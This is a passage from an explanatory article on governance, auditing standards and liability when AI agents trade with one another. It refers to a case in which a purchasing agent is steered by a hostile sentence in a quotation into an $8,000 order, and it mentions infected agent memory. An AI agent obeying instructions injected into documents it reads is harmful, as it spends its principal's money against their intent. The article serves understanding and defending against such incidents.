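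Nobody can reverse a disclosure. Bob's principal can switch pharmacies if the current one is disclosed, but can't change a disclosed disability. If the purchasing agent has sent out a price agreement, the manufacturer can only notify the supplier whose prices the agent revealed.

IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) quotes Arvind Parthasarathi, who heads the incident-response company CYGNVS. He advises firms to assume that an incident will happen and that nobody will clearly be at fault, and says some AI incidents reach full force within 90 minutes. That is too little time to find out whom to call. Firms whose agents trade with each other should therefore agree on a joint plan that covers whom to contact at each firm, who may suspend trade, how long both keep their logs, and how they will divide the cost of the clean-up. Firms that have not traded before can exchange a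 short version of the plan with their first order.

### Several authorities instead of one

In open environments, according to Reid and colleagues, any governance that exists is polycentric, meaning that several independent authorities each cover part of the same domain. For the manufacturer's incident, the work could be divided as follows:

| Step | Who can act alone | Whose help they need |
|---|---|---|
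| Stop the agent | Its owner | The hosting company, if the owner has lost control |
| Revoke a key or grant | The owner or the issuer | Every counterparty, which has to check for revocation |
| Warn other firms | Any owner | Relays and registries, to reach firms the owner doesn't know |
| Clean infected memory | Each agent's owner | The other affected owners |
| Hold or return a payment | The bank, card company or escrow company | The recipient, once it has the money |
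| Order compensation | An arbitrator or court | A court with power over the debtor's assets |

Independent authorities can disagree. If an issuer restores the manufacturer's credential while a blocklist still names its domain, each supplier has to decide which to follow. Reid and colleagues also find coordination gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, and they don't examine cases where a human principal breaks agreed rules. Fraud is therefore still a matter for the courts and the police.

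An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls for a neutral layer, modelled on the domain-name system, that would let anyone look up which organisation is behind an agent. This would have shortened the search for Charlie's principal, but it wouldn't by itself have exposed Alice.

Standards for linking records are at an early stage. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that existing logs capture isolated events but don't consistently show who delegated what, what the user intended, or how permissions changed. The draft proposes linking records of agents' interactions to evidence about the software involved and receipts from a transparency log.

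In May 2026 they proposed an IETF working group called AUDIT. In the thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati objected that the work seemed to overlap considerably with WIMSE and OAuth. The IETF declined Kühlewind's first request for a session on 6 July, but the session took place at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. Its agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, three use cases and a draft charter. The IETF uses such sessions to gauge support for a working group, not to create one. It is unclear whether the session led to a decision, so owners can't yet count on a common format.

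NIST is also still gathering requirements. Its February 2026 concept paper drew about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update, with more favouring adapting existing standards than starting afresh. NIST is looking first for baseline ways to identify agents, distinguish them from people and establish who delegated authority to them. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has set up a group on the same questions, which is due to meet in person for the first time on 30 November. A World Bank assessment of public digital infrastructure rated methods of authenticating the person who approves an action as strong, but described methods of confirming that an action is within an agent's authority as still "to be built".

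None of these bodies can make a company pay for damage. Biometric Update sees an arrangement emerging in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce obligations and independent evaluators check compliance, but it is not yet settled who has the power to enforce what.

### Who pays

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If her agent exceeds her budget or buys something she told it not to, someone has to bear the loss. Records of who was involved and what each was allowed to do would help decide who should bear it.

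Courts mostly apply older rules. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly all US states have adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The manufacturer would probably owe the $8,000 because its agent signed the order and stayed within the grant. Its case would be stronger if the hostile sentence came from the supplier's quotation. It might also try to recover the money from the company that sold it the purchasing software, if their contract allows that.

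Payment law offers some protection, but it wasn't written for AI agents. At a panel reported by Biometric Update, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. A firm that pays by bank transfer can't rely on those rules. A large body of law also covers delegation, but it was written for human representatives such as estate agents. Rinearson expects regulation to be needed in the long term.

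Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. A person signs a time-limited delegation that ties the agent's actions to them, so they can't later disown the agent. They also pledge collateral. Ramil and colleagues argue that arbitration after the event is too slow when a single malicious action can empty a pool of funds.

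A victim also needs the swindler's name to sue, but the framework accepts existing human identifiers, including simple DIDs, which may not lead to a name. The collateral would remain if the swindler vanished, but it might not cover the losses. For example, if an agent leaves three suppliers with unpaid bills of $8,000 each and its principal pledged $10,000, the suppliers recover about 42 cents on the dollar.
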